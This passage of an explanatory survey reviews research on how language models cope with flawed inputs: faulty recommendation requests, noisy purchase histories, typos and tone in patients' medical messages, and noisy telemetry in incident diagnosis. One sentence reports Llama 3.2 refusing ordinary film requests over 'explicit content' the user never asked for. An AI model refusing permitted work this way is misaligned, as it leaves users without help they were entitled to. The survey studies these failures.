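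Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics problems. Here, the choice of candidates may have made it worse, since a model that interprets its task as recommending something is less likely to return nothing. A prompt could explicitly allow the model to reply that no candidate fits, and an operator could test whether that brings more of these objections into the final answer.

Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Chen and colleagues sorted each model's replies into ten equal groups by reasoning length. The composite score peaked at 0.562 in the third-shortest group and fell to 0.299 in the longest. Difficult requests may lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers adjusted for the model, the type of fault, the domain and the input length. Detection then rose with reasoning length and levelled off, while the composite score still fell at the long end. Some of that fall may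 come from the test's limit of 6,000 tokens per reply. Reasoning in the longest group typically took about 4,900 tokens, which could have left too little room for a full answer in some cases.

### Removing fields that don't matter

Most of the data a recommender receives is irrelevant to a given request. The data for the gallon-bottle request, for example, included the grip size of a barbell and the sales rank of a skipping rope. To test whether irrelevant data hurts performance, Chen and colleagues manually removed auxiliary fields from 400 requests, kept the evidence that made each request faulty, and ran all 11 models again.

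| Measure | Full data | Reduced data |
|---|---|---|
| Composite score | 0.532 | 0.670 |
| Replies with invented or outside facts | 12.3% | 10.8% |
| Replies that distorted real evidence | 20.0% | 13.8% |

The composite score rose by 0.1384, a larger gain than switching between any two of the nine stronger models would have produced. The result also shows that more context is not always better, since replies distorted the evidence less often when there was less of it.

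However, the researchers knew what was wrong with each request before they cut any details, and they chose what to keep based on the type of fault. If a request contradicted a café's opening times, they kept the opening times and dropped the café's other details. If a request omitted a deciding detail, they kept the competing candidates and the field that would have decided between them. In the weight-bench case, the prompt therefore kept two benches and a weight limit, which almost shows which number is missing.

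A live system has to select the relevant fields based on the request, which may itself be wrong. Suppose a customer writes that a café is closed on Sundays and asks for somewhere else to eat. A program that treated the claim as true would drop the café, along with the opening times that show the customer is mistaken. The 0.1384 is therefore better read as an estimate of the gain from near-perfect selection than of the gain from an automatic filter. The 400 requests were also easier than the whole collection, on which the average composite score was 0.438.

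### Noise in the user's history

So far, the fault has been in the request. Histories have faults too, because they record behaviour, and behaviour is an imperfect guide to taste. People click by accident, buy presents and share accounts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RobustExplain*, tested how such noise affects the explanations that language models write for recommendations, such as "because you often buy running gear". (They are a different group from the Zhang, Koyejo and Yang who wrote *The Illusion of Robustness*.)

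The researchers created an artificial shop with 200 products in seven categories and 100 customers, each with 10 to 50 past interactions, and used 20 of those customers in the test. They prompted the model with a customer's history and one recommended product, and asked it to explain the recommendation. They then added noise to the history and asked again, using five kinds of noise at five levels each.

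| Noise | What it imitates | Change from level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random items | Accidental clicks | Adds 1 to 5 random products |
| Shuffled order | Late or wrong timestamps | Shuffles 20% to 100% of the history |
| Dilution | Shared accounts and presents | Adds 1 to 5 items from the customer's least-used categories |
| Drift | Changing interests | Replaces a growing share of the history, up to 50% |
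| Missing values | Incomplete records | Removes a growing share of ratings, times and categories, up to about 50% |

Five extra products are a 50% increase for a customer with ten interactions but only 10% for one with 50, so the same noise level can mean different proportions of noise.

Zhang and colleagues measured stability by comparing the explanations before and after each change. Their score is a weighted average of similarity in word counts, keyword overlap, phrasing overlap and similarity in length. Identical explanations score 1. They gave similarity in word counts the most weight but did not publish the weights.

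This test was again prompt-only and covered four open models. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.532, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion scored 0.519, and the two smallest models, with 7 and 8 billion, both scored 0.492. Zhang and colleagues call this moderate robustness.

The keyword measure divides the number of keywords that two explanations share by the number of different keywords across both. If one explanation of a phone mentions "camera", "battery" and "price" and another mentions "camera", "battery" and "screen", they share two of four keywords and score 0.5, though both might be accurate. A score near 0.5 therefore does not mean that half the explanations changed their meaning.

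Zhang and colleagues also report no repeat runs on unchanged histories, so their study cannot separate the effect of noise from the usual randomness of generated text. The results suggest that randomness accounts for much of the difference. If noise were the main cause, five random products should have a noticeably larger effect than one, yet the average score was 0.533 at the mildest level and 0.524 at the most severe. The researchers interpret the flat results as a sign that models rely on a customer's broad preferences, but ordinary variation in wording would also produce them.

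It is also unclear from the data which kind of noise is worst. In the main table, shuffled order is the hardest, with an average score of 0.506, and drift is the easiest, with 0.512. In one passage of the text, however, dilution is the hardest and missing values are the easiest. The differences are too small to help decide which data to clean first.

Even a real change in an explanation doesn't necessarily make the recommendation worse. The test compared pairs of explanations for the same product, so the quality of the choice never varied. In one example, a customer who mostly bought beauty products received a recommendation for skincare. After the researchers added sports purchases to the history, the explanation also mentioned the customer's "active lifestyle preferences". If someone else in the household bought the sports items, the new explanation is wrong about the customer, but the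 skincare product still suits her just as well. If she has taken up running, the new explanation is more accurate than the old one.

A better test would compare explanations with what the user valued. *Learning to Rank Explanations for Recommendation with Language Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2026) did this with a model trained to choose statements from reviews. Giving the model another user's history made its choices worse, while altering the item's details had less effect.

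### When genuine history gets in the way

Measuring noise in recommendations themselves requires a score for the choice. *HYPERHARNESS* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides such scores for several ways of using a person's history. One baseline, called long context, pastes the most recent records into the prompt, up to a limit of 32,768 tokens, and is close to a prompt-only recommender. Another gives the model no history, so comparing the two shows what the pasted history contributes.

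The PersonaMemv3 benchmark includes tasks that ask for recommendations and tasks that call for restraint, where the assistant should leave personal information out. Higher scores are better on both.

| Model | Recommendation, no history | Recommendation, pasted history | Restraint, no history | Restraint, pasted history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.9 | 36.7 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.5 | 36.5 | 78.8 | 67.4 |
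| GPT-5.6-Luna | 23.9 | 36.2 | 86.3 | 80.5 |

Pasting the user's history into the prompt improved every model's recommendations but also made every model more likely to use the history when it was irrelevant. The records were the same in both cases, so whether a record was noise depended on the request. A list of favourite comedies helps a model choose a film, but the model may also bring it up when the user wants help with a letter. Cleaning the history once, before any request arrives, can't solve this problem.

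In a second benchmark, Mem-PAL, the model chooses among possible solutions to a user's problem based on that user's preferences. Pasting in recent history in bulk was hardly better than providing none, changing the three models' scores by +1.9, −0.4 and +1.0 points.

Tan and colleagues propose a system much more elaborate than a prompt. A separate model reads each user's history and writes a small program for that user, which selects records for each request and adds advice on how to use them. The researchers improved the procedure for writing these programs over up to ten rounds, using scores from a separate group of training users, without retraining the model that answers. With Qwen3.5-9B, the system scored 39.3 on recommendation and 77.7 on restraint, better than either baseline on both. With the other two models, it scored higher on restraint than pasting in the history, but lower than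 providing no history.

### Deleted history and irrelevant history

Tan and colleagues then compared two kinds of defect in the histories. They selected records containing about 25% or 50% of the text in a user's history and either deleted those records or replaced their text with passages from museum, geological and observatory catalogues. Both versions lose the same information about the user, so any difference in score should come from the irrelevant text.

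On Mem-PAL at the 50% level, their trained system scored 9.16 points lower with the irrelevant text than with the deletions. The scale runs from −100 to 100, but the methods in the main comparison scored only between about 21 and 33, so a 9-point difference is large. Moderate amounts of irrelevant text had little effect on the system's scores on PersonaMemv3 and a third benchmark, MemoryCD, which tests predictions about household products from purchases in other categories. Tan and colleagues suggest that filtering is harder in Mem-PAL's short logs, which have fewer good records to rely on.

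The 9.16-point gap comes from a small test, with 12 users per benchmark, 109 questions on Mem-PAL, one answering model and one random selection of records. The system also wrote a new program for every condition, so part of the gap may come from differences in program quality. Mem-PAL scores rose and fell unevenly as the researchers varied how much of the history they kept, which suggests that chance had a considerable effect.

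The figure also can't be applied to a prompt-only recommender, because it comes from a trained system that selects records before the model answers. A recommender that pastes in the whole history has no such filter, so it could be affected more. But its model would read the catalogue text directly and might easily recognise that a description of a rock sample is unrelated to the user.

The inserted text was also irrelevant rather than misleading, as a bad purchase history usually is. A passage about minerals gives no false information about anyone's taste, but a housemate's purchases look exactly like the user's own and suggest the wrong products. Such purchases are probably harder to filter out than museum catalogues because nothing in the text marks them as noise.

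The deletion results are more encouraging. On PersonaMemv3, the trained system scored well above the baseline that had the full history pasted in, even with only the most recent 10% of the records in the part of the history it learned from. The loss was milder than it sounds, because the system could still access later records as the test went on. An operator of a prompt-only recommender could easily run a similar comparison by pasting in only the latest tenth of each history and checking whether the recommendations get worse.

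## Typing errors, tone and irrelevant details in requests for advice

A request for advice can contain every necessary fact and still be badly written. Suppose two patients each write that their ankle has been swollen for three days, but one misspells "swollen", uses no capital letters and ends with three exclamation marks. The medical facts are identical, so a prompt-only system should give both patients the same advice. Unlike a stray purchase in a user's history, these flaws in wording don't add wrong information about the user.

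### Separating wording from chance

An evaluator can test whether advice depends on wording by changing the text of a request without changing the relevant facts, then comparing the answers. Repeat runs on the unchanged text show how much the answers vary by chance.

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator runs 100 invented patient messages twice, and the advice differs between the two runs in 6 cases. When she adds typing errors and runs the messages again, the advice differs from the first run in 14 cases. The flip rate is 14%, but about 6 of those percentage points would probably have appeared without the typing errors, which leaves about 8 that can be attributed to them.

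An accuracy drop doesn't need this subtraction, because random gains and losses cancel out on average if both runs are equally random.

Turning down a model's randomness doesn't remove the need for a control. Lacalamita (2026), in *PARSE*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, sent three models the same 200 film requests ten times each at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise random choice. The lists of ten films still varied. Their average overlap, measured as shared titles divided by all the different titles in both lists, was between 0.90 and 0.95. (Two lists with nine films in common score 9/11, or 0.82.)

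### Nine changes to patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) studied medical advice, using repeat runs as a control. They started with 61 questions from invented cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out cases of sex-specific conditions such as ovarian or prostate cancer. They then made nine changes to each message, using a language model to change the patient's gender and tone and simple text rules to make the other changes.

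GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model with medical training, answered the patients using prompts alone. In a separate run, the smaller Llama model recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or get a test, referral or other medical resource.

The table shows how much more often the advice changed when the message was altered than when the original was rerun, in percentage points averaged over the four models. The last column counts patients the models wrongly switched to managing at home, judged against clinicians' answers.

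| Change to the message | Home care | Visit | Test or referral | Wrongly switched to home care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.82 | 1.73 | 2.69 | 5.07 |
| Gender removed | 7.38 | 2.66 | 2.65 | 3.28 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.78 | 1.84 | 1.49 | 2.27 |
| Colourful tone | 12.93 | 5.42 | 6.88 | 5.90 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.77 | 2.47 | 2.20 | 3.05 |
| Typing errors | 7.01 | 3.14 | 0.88 | 1.79 |
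| Extra spaces | 6.40 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 3.09 |
| All lower case | 5.97 | 1.32 | 2.10 | 4.57 |
| All upper case | 5.43 | 2.08 | 1.04 | 2.94 |

Colourful language had the largest effect, but the lower-case result is the most convincing evidence of a fault. Removing capital letters takes away no medical information, yet it changed the home-care advice in about 6% more cases than chance did (±2.4 points). Many of those changes were harmful.

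Overall accuracy barely moved, according to Gourabathina and colleagues, so the accuracy drop alone would have hidden these errors.

Using a model to read the answers is a weakness of the design. The repeat runs account for its random mistakes, but not for mistakes that the new wording causes indirectly. For instance, if the model giving advice replied to colourful messages in a chattier style, the model reading its answers might mistake friendliness for reassurance.

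In a second experiment, the same models had to name the diagnosis in 1,333 exam-style cases. Accuracy fell by about 7% on average across seven of the changes, excluding the two changes of tone. The average fall was nearly the same whether the model read a single description (7.5%) or took part in a conversation of several turns (7.6%), so this experiment doesn't support the researchers' claim that conversation amplifies the problem.

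### Medical students and the same questions

These results don't show whether people would also change their advice. To find out, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (*The MedPerturb Dataset*, 2025) put the three questions to 36 medical students and tested four models, again with prompting alone, on the same questions. The models were GPT-4, two Llama models and a larger Palmyra-Med.

The dataset has 800 texts. Half of the 200 original cases are patient messages, each in five versions: the original, one with the patient's gender swapped, one with it removed, one in uncertain language and one in colourful language. The other half are exam-style cases, each in three formats: the original description, a conversation between an AI doctor and an AI patient, and a summary of that conversation. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

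On the patient messages, the students recommended home care about 37 percentage points more often than the models. The models almost never recommended it and almost always recommended a test or referral.

The researchers concluded that gender and tone affected the models' answers more than the students'. They based this on mutual information, which measures how much the answer to one version of a case helps predict the answer to another, and they treated a higher value as a sign of more stable decisions. But mutual information is also low when the answers vary little, so the comparison is unfair to a model that nearly always gives the same answer.

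A model that recommends home care to 2 patients in 100 and never changes its answer would have mutual information of only 0.14 bits, because its answers barely vary from patient to patient. A group of students that recommends home care to 40 in 100 and changes its answer in 10 cases, five in each direction, would have about 0.51 bits. The students would score more than three times as high even though only they changed any answers. MedPerturb's models were close to the first case on home care and tests, so the result is weak evidence that they were more sensitive than the students.

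Format changes affected the students more than the models. When the students read summaries, they recommended home care over 30% more often and tests or referrals 20% less often, while the models' overall recommendations stayed much the same. Different students read each version and they often disagreed, so some advice on individual cases was bound to change, but ordinary disagreement wouldn't move the advice so far in one direction.

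A more likely explanation, which Gourabathina and colleagues also consider, is that the rewriting lost or obscured information. The AI patient answered only what the AI doctor asked, so any symptom the doctor didn't ask about would be missing from both the conversation and the summary. The students would then have been responding to incomplete context. The models' stability would not count in their favour, since a model that recommends tests for nearly everyone will still do so when facts are missing.

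### Triage with practising physicians

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) compares five prompted models with ten physicians, rather than students, on 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases. The physicians had 12 years of experience on average. GPT-4o wrote the altered versions, which again swapped or removed the patient's gender or made the tone colourful or uncertain. It changed the tone only in the two collections that contain patients' own messages.

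The three yes-or-no questions were the same as before. The correct answer to each was the majority vote of three physicians who read the original version. The researchers ran each model three times per version and used its most common answer.

On the original texts, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. The physicians' figure indicates how debatable the decisions were. If the researchers scored each physician against a majority that included the physician's own vote, the three must have split two to one on more than a quarter of the decisions.

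Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.11 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.91. DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 points under every change. MedGemma-27B, a model with medical training, had the lowest accuracy on the original texts but never lost more than 3.62 points, so high accuracy on the original texts did not reliably indicate stability.

Some of the rewrites may have accidentally changed the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority answer was the same for both versions. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of rewrite.

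| | Overall | Test or referral | Visit | Home care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.5 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.6 | −6.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −15.6 | −16.3 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −19.5 | −12.5 | −0.7 |

MedGemma was about as stable as the physicians on visits and tests, and DeepSeek was nearly as stable as they were on home care. DeepSeek's overall figure looks wrong, because its three results average −10.9 and the overall figure in every other row matches the average of that row's results to within rounding, but either figure would be a large loss.

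The researchers selected cases in which the physicians' majority had not changed, so the figure in the physicians' row was almost certain to be near zero. The table is good evidence that models changed their recommendations where physicians did not, but it can't show how stable physicians are in general. The full set of cases is a better comparison for that, and there too the physicians' accuracy fell much less than GPT-4o's when the tone changed.

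All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and GPT-4o was more than two years old when the study appeared. None of these medical studies tested the leading models of 2026, so the exact losses may not apply to them.

The direction of the errors is also hard to predict. In *The Medium is the Message*, changing the wording led models to recommend less care. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, the models already recommended more unnecessary care than the physicians did, and changes in wording often made this worse. The two studies used different models and collected the answers differently, and either difference could explain the contrast. An operator can't compensate by making a system more cautious, because in some models that would add to the unnecessary visits.

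### Details that have nothing to do with the case

A patient may also mention things that don't matter. He might describe his chest pain and add that his neighbour has diabetes, or that he has been reading about the Great Depression. A careless reader could take diabetes as part of his medical history and depression as a symptom.

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) added statements of both kinds to questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Accuracy fell by 17.9% in the worst case and typically by less. Retrieval and additional medical training did not solve the problem, and in some cases made performance worse.

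Exam questions have a known correct answer, so errors are easier to identify here than in triage. But real patients' irrelevant remarks may be less distracting than sentences a researcher designed to mislead.

### Film requests with typing errors

Film recommendations have no correct answer, so Lacalamita measured how the recommended films changed as a group. The 200 original requests followed a template. In one, the user asked for a "raw" film and no "over-marketed fluff".

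A program made 127 grammatical variants of each request, using every combination of seven changes such as dropping "is" or "the". It also made six variants with typing errors. Five of these changed roughly 60% of the letters in about 15% of the words. The sixth shuffled the inner letters of every word with at least four letters, so that "searching" became "shncierag". Most people's typing errors are much milder than these.

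GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and a DeepSeek model (7 billion), all small or old by 2026 standards, each received a request in the prompt and had to return ten titles. Lacalamita looked up the titles in IMDb, an online film database, and compared each list with the one for the original request. The table shows the two most disruptive kinds of error. Run-to-run variation is the typical standard deviation of a list's average rating over the ten repeat runs.

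| Model | Run-to-run variation in rating | Rating change, misplaced spaces | Rating change, shuffled letters | IMDb votes, misplaced spaces | IMDb votes, shuffled letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.033 | +0.031 | +0.036 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.024 | +0.628 | +0.361 | 4.9 times | 2.7 times |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.039 | +0.325 | +0.233 | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |

When the request contained misplaced spaces, Llama recommended films with about five times as many votes, which indicate how widely seen a film is. The share of action films among its recommendations rose by 16 percentage points, and the share of dramas fell by 10.

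None of GPT-4o-mini's rating changes was statistically significant, but the films it recommended became somewhat more popular, and that change was significant. Grammatical changes had little effect on ratings in any model, though they raised the typical number of votes for Llama's films by 12% to 19%.

Every significant change in the popularity of the recommended films was an increase, whereas random confusion would also have produced some shifts towards obscure films. Lacalamita suggests that when errors obscure a request, the model relies more on what it would recommend to anyone, which is mostly famous films. The user gets no sign that this has happened.

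Llama returned a usable list for every original request but not for 5.9% of those with typing errors, sometimes because it refused to recommend "explicit content" that the user had not requested. DeepSeek returned no usable list for about 13% of requests, whether or not they contained typing errors.

Lacalamita tested dialect on 1,411 scenarios about sharing students' personal information, not on the film requests. The models rated each scenario's acceptability on a five-point scale. Rewriting a scenario in African American Vernacular English changed GPT-4o-mini's rating in 41.7% of cases and lowered it by 0.67 points on average. Indian English changed it in 30.5% of cases and raised it by 0.23 points. Single grammatical changes altered 7% to 13% of ratings.

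The repeat runs covered only the film requests, so some of those changes may be due to chance. The dialect versions are also questionable, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them. In its version of young people's slang, a university librarian became a "book guru". If the other dialects were similarly exaggerated, the models may have been responding to wording that few real users would write.

### When a changed answer is an error

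A treatment recommendation should never change because of dialect, lower-case letters or an extra space. If a rewrite changes one of these and keeps the facts, any consistent change in the recommendation is an error. The same is nearly always true of typing errors. A rare exception is when a patient who normally writes clearly suddenly sends garbled text, which can be a sign of a stroke.

Tone is harder to judge because it may carry information about urgency. For colourful language, MedPerturb instructed the rewriting model to add words such as "really" and "very". "My chest hurts" could then become "my chest really hurts", which describes worse pain. For uncertain language, the added words were "maybe" and "think", which could turn a definite symptom into a doubtful one. A doctor might reasonably respond to either change.

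The direction of the change helps to separate the two possibilities. A model that treated colourful language as a sign of severe symptoms should recommend more care. In *The Medium is the Message*, colourful messages instead led to more advice to stay at home, and much of that advice was wrong. Some doctors might also discount a patient who sounds dramatic, but that is a poor standard for a model.

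Some of the changes after a gender swap may also be medically sound. The researchers removed cases about pregnancy, prostate cancer and similar conditions, but a patient's sex affects the likelihood of many illnesses that both men and women get, including heart disease.

Having physicians read both versions, as in *Sense and Sensitivity*, is a sensible way to check whether a rewrite has changed the case, but it can miss changes in the facts that don't affect the physicians' answer. For example, a patient whose pain goes from moderate to severe may need a clinic visit either way.

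The user's request can provide a standard for judging film recommendations. Someone who asks to avoid over-marketed films gets a worse recommendation if a typing error makes the model suggest more popular ones. If the user didn't mention popularity, a shift toward popular films doesn't by itself show that they would like the recommendations any less.

An evaluator should also include changes that ought to alter the answer, such as adding that the swollen ankle has turned blue. Otherwise a model that recommends a clinic visit to every patient would pass the test with a flip rate of zero.

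## Finding the cause of an incident in logs and metrics

A large online service usually consists of many small programs, or components, that call one another. When one fails, the components that depend on it slow down or fail too. In an online shop that researchers use for testing, a slow shipping component also slows the checkout and the front page. Root cause analysis means working out which component caused the problem and which ones only show its effects.

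Engineers find the cause of an incident using telemetry, the records a running system produces. Metrics are numbers taken at regular intervals, such as memory use. Logs are lines of text that components write as they run. Traces record each call between components and how long it took.

OpenRCA, a public benchmark for this task, contains 335 faults in three systems: a telecom service, a bank and the online shop. For each fault, a model gets half an hour of telemetry and is asked for the faulty component, the fault type, the start time, or some combination of these. An answer is fully correct only if every requested part is right, with the time accurate to within a minute.

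### What reaches the model

Half an hour of this telemetry is roughly 2 gigabytes (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026, *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*). That is far too much for a prompt, so a program first has to pick out whatever looks abnormal and describe it in text. If the program leaves out the faulty component, the model can't find it. If it includes dozens of alarming but harmless readings, the model has to separate them from the real fault using only the prompt.

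In *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave several general models the same prompts, built with the filter from an earlier system called OpsAgent. Apart from the filter, this was a prompt-only test. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both strong models from 2026, got 10.5% and 10.6% of incidents fully correct, while three small open models got 3.7% to 3.9%. The stronger models did clearly better but still failed on about nine incidents in ten, so the researchers examined what the filter put into the prompt.

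### Signals that look odd on an ordinary day

The filter gives each metric a deviation score:

*z* = |*v* − *μ*| / *σ*

Here *v* is the most extreme value in the incident window, and *μ* and *σ* are the metric's mean and standard deviation (its typical spread) over a short interval just before the window. The filter flags any metric with a score above 3.

A short interval can badly understate how much a metric normally varies. Suppose that a program's memory use rises and falls in a regular cycle, and that the five readings before the incident happen to be 500, 510, 520, 530 and 540 megabytes. Their mean is 520 and their standard deviation about 14. A reading of 800 then scores almost 20, which looks like an emergency. If the mean over a whole day is 650 and the standard deviation 150, the same reading scores 1 and is entirely ordinary. (These numbers are invented.)

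Lee and colleagues saw something similar when they ran the filter on ten-minute windows of the bank's telemetry from periods without any fault. On one server, a Java program's memory use rises and falls every five minutes as the program clears out data it no longer needs. The filter flagged this metric in 97% of the fault-free windows. When they calculated the mean and standard deviation from the whole fault-free period instead, the figure fell to 4%.

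The same server's cache memory crossed the threshold in only 17 windows in ten days, and 13 of those fell within incidents, which made it a very good warning sign. But the prompt listed both metrics in the same format and didn't indicate that one crossed the threshold almost constantly and the other almost never.

Logs and traces had the same problem. The filter kept log lines that contained words such as "error" and "failure". Java writes "Allocation Failure" during routine memory clearing, so the filter flagged these lines in 82% to 87% of fault-free windows. For traces, the filter set its threshold for slow calls from the incident window itself, so some calls looked slow in every window.

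The true cause was among the candidates in 99% of the bank's incident windows, but a filter that flags so much will usually include the right component. The true cause had the largest deviation score in only 8% of the windows, which is hardly better than choosing a component at random. By Gopal and Krishnan's count, only 14 of the bank's components can be the answer, so a random choice would be right about 7% of the time.

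### Adding a profile of normal operation

The remedy that Lee and colleagues propose is simple. For each metric and type of log line, a program counts how often the filter flags it when nothing is wrong:

*r* = fault-free windows in which the filter flags the signal / all fault-free windows

The prompt then includes this frequency beside the deviation score, for example "fires in 0.39% of normal windows". For traces, it includes a comparison with their normal speed instead.

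Unlike the old prompt, the new one also uses deviation scores based on the whole fault-free period, lists the components with the rarest signals first, and gives the time when each metric first crossed the threshold. In the bank data, the component listed first was the true cause in two-thirds of incidents.

The researchers then trained the model too, so the effect of the profiles has to be separated from that of training. The table shows the share of fully correct answers for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, averaged over OpenRCA's three systems.

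| Model and input | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, old prompt | 4.3% |
| 4 billion parameters, profiles | 20% |
| 4 billion parameters, profiles and training | 33% |
| 14 billion parameters, profiles | 26% |
| 14 billion parameters, profiles and training | 34% |

For the smaller model, the profiles added about 16 points and training added another 13. An operator who can only write prompts and prepare data could get only the first gain. With profiles but no training, the smaller model also did better than Claude Opus 5 without profiles, although the two tests may not have covered exactly the same incidents. Lee and colleagues did not report giving the profiles to Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is unclear how much the strongest models would gain from them.

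The 16-point improvement can't all be credited to the printed frequencies, because the comparison introduces the new scores, order and times together. The order alone may account for much of it. For the bank, a program that always named the first component on the list would be right about the component in two-thirds of incidents. It could not give the type of fault, though, which remained the weakest part of the model's answers.

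Profiles also need enough history. With about half a day of fault-free data, the trained model's average score fell by at most 3.4 points. With 1.7 hours, its score on the bank fell by 29.1 points. More than a quarter of the flagged metrics had never crossed the threshold in such a short record, so the prompt presented them as if they crossed it only during faults.

The study used fault-free periods from before and after each incident, but an operator working during an outage has only the earlier ones. In a live system, a profile can also go out of date when traffic or the software changes.

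### When the answer ignores the analysis

A model may not use the information in its prompt, even when the prompt is good. To see how the small Qwen3 model reached its conclusions, Lee and colleagues collected 640 responses to the old prompts, eight for each of 80 bank incidents. Claude Opus 5 classified the reasoning, and the researchers reviewed the classifications.

In every response, the model compared several components and considered how the fault might have spread. But in 76% of responses it justified its final choice by citing a large deviation score, and in 68% the choice did not match its own analysis of the spread. In one case, the model reasoned that the fault probably began upstream of the application servers, then named an application server as the cause because its memory use was high. In 66% of responses, it attributed one component's reading to another.

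This resembles the recommendation requests in which models noticed a faulty premise but didn't mention it in the reply. The problem persisted with profiles. For one fault in a fourth system, the untrained model mentioned the right machine in its reasoning in seven of eight responses but chose it in only one.

Lee and colleagues tried to improve the model's approach by adding a correct diagnosis of another incident to the old prompt as a worked example.

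| Worked example | Right component named first |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Same faulty component as the new incident | 56% |
| Same component, with names hidden | 21% |
| Different faulty component | 9% |

When the example named a different component, 44% of the answers repeated that name. The model had mostly learned a name to copy, and little about how to diagnose a fault. An operator who tests a prompt on incidents similar to its example could easily overestimate how well the prompt works.

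### Auditing the failures on OpenRCA

Gopal and Krishnan looked for the same kind of error in a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Their system was further from prompt-only, since a program extracted unusual readings in advance and the model could call tools to search logs and traces.

An audit covered 70 faults from one of the shop's two deployments. For each fault, an agent received the correct answer, tried to build a chain of evidence leading to it, and then compared that chain with the original reasoning. A wrong answer counted as a reasoning failure if the agent found evidence for the right one. If the agent found none, the data counted as ambiguous.

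| Part of the answer | Correct | Wrong, evidence found | Wrong, no evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
| Type of fault | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Start time | 31 | 38 | 1 |

The agent found evidence for the correct answer to 120 of the 130 parts the model got wrong (92%). This is an upper limit on how many the model could have got right, because the agent already knew the correct answers and may have found support for them in data that would also have supported other answers. Two site reliability engineers mostly agreed with the audit on a sample of 30 items, but they had also seen the correct answers, so their agreement doesn't remove this bias.

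The model's notes also left out some of the evidence in the extracted files. In one incident, the true cause was a shipping component that was reading enormous amounts of data from disk, with one measurement at 2,410 megabytes. The notes described this only as "very large fs reads" but gave a figure for the checkout component, 15.5 megabytes, which was about 155 times smaller. Without both numbers in the notes, the two components were harder to compare. The model blamed checkout and dismissed shipping as a later side effect.

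### The pull of the earliest anomaly

Gopal and Krishnan report that OpenRCA's own agent, which writes code to search the raw telemetry, often failed to examine all the files and tended to choose the first anomaly it detected. They base this on the runs they watched and did not measure how often it happened.

A related instruction in the researchers' own system told the model to rank candidates by when their anomalies began and keep the earliest. On the shop's second deployment, deleting that instruction raised the number of fully correct answers from 11 to 19 out of 78 and reduced the typical error in the start time from 700 seconds to 34.

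A likely explanation is that the benchmark's faults are close together. On the first deployment, half of them began within 26.6 minutes of the one before, which is less than the length of a window, so the first readings in a window may still show the previous fault. With the instruction, 53% of predicted start times fell exactly on the edge of the window, compared with 15% without it.

The researchers ran this comparison only once and treat it as descriptive. In a service with rare faults, the earliest anomaly could be a much better guide to the cause. But incidents in real services sometimes overlap, and a rule that a person would apply with judgment can do harm when a model applies it literally.

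Knowledge about specific faults helped more. Gopal and Krishnan had a model turn the 70 audits into rules about which readings, such as a sudden jump in disk reads from almost nothing, indicate which fault. Adding these rules to the prompt on the second deployment raised the score from 11 to 28 out of 78, a statistically significant gain. Rules that the same model wrote from fault and metric names alone raised it only to 15. The useful rules relied on 70 faults whose causes people had already identified correctly, and a new service won't have that record.

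### When the logs lack the decisive event

All of this assumes that the evidence exists somewhere, and sometimes it doesn't. *LogPilot* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes production services at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, where a request might return an error code even though every component it passed through recorded only routine messages.

In the most instructive case, an attempt to create a group of servers failed because the image type was invalid. The component that detected the error logged it as routine information and did not return it to the service that made the request. Meanwhile, a storage component logged a warning even though it had reported success. A filter that kept only warnings and errors would have removed the entry showing the cause and left the irrelevant storage warning.

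Most of LogPilot's steps come before the diagnosis. A model reads the rule that triggered the alert and writes a program to find the requests responsible. Other code collects every log line for each request, removes repeated events and puts the rest in order. It then groups similar requests, and the model diagnoses one from each group. The prompt also includes an instruction to report when the logs are insufficient or contradictory.

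Jiang and colleagues tested the system on 202 real alerts and compared it with simpler methods using the same family of models. Adding up their results for four services gives these totals:

| Method | Exactly the right components |
|---|---|
| A sample of the logs pasted into the prompt | 37% |
| Warnings and errors only, with past procedures | 46% |
| An agent that writes code to search the logs | 50% |
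| LogPilot | 75% |

The first row is the closest to a prompt-only system. It shows how much an operator can lose by randomly sampling logs to shorten them, which may break up the sequence of events that explains a failure. These are the company's results for its own product on its own services.

The paper gives no figures for how often the model correctly reports that the logs are insufficient, or how often it names a cause anyway. Models rarely abstain in other tests, so the instruction alone is weak protection against unsupported answers. Engineers accepted 84.21% of LogPilot's reports in production, counting partly correct ones. However, the published percentages match 23 correct, 9 partly correct and 6 wrong reports out of 38, so the feedback may cover only a few dozen of the more than 3,500 alerts the system handled.

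### Calling almost everything anomalous

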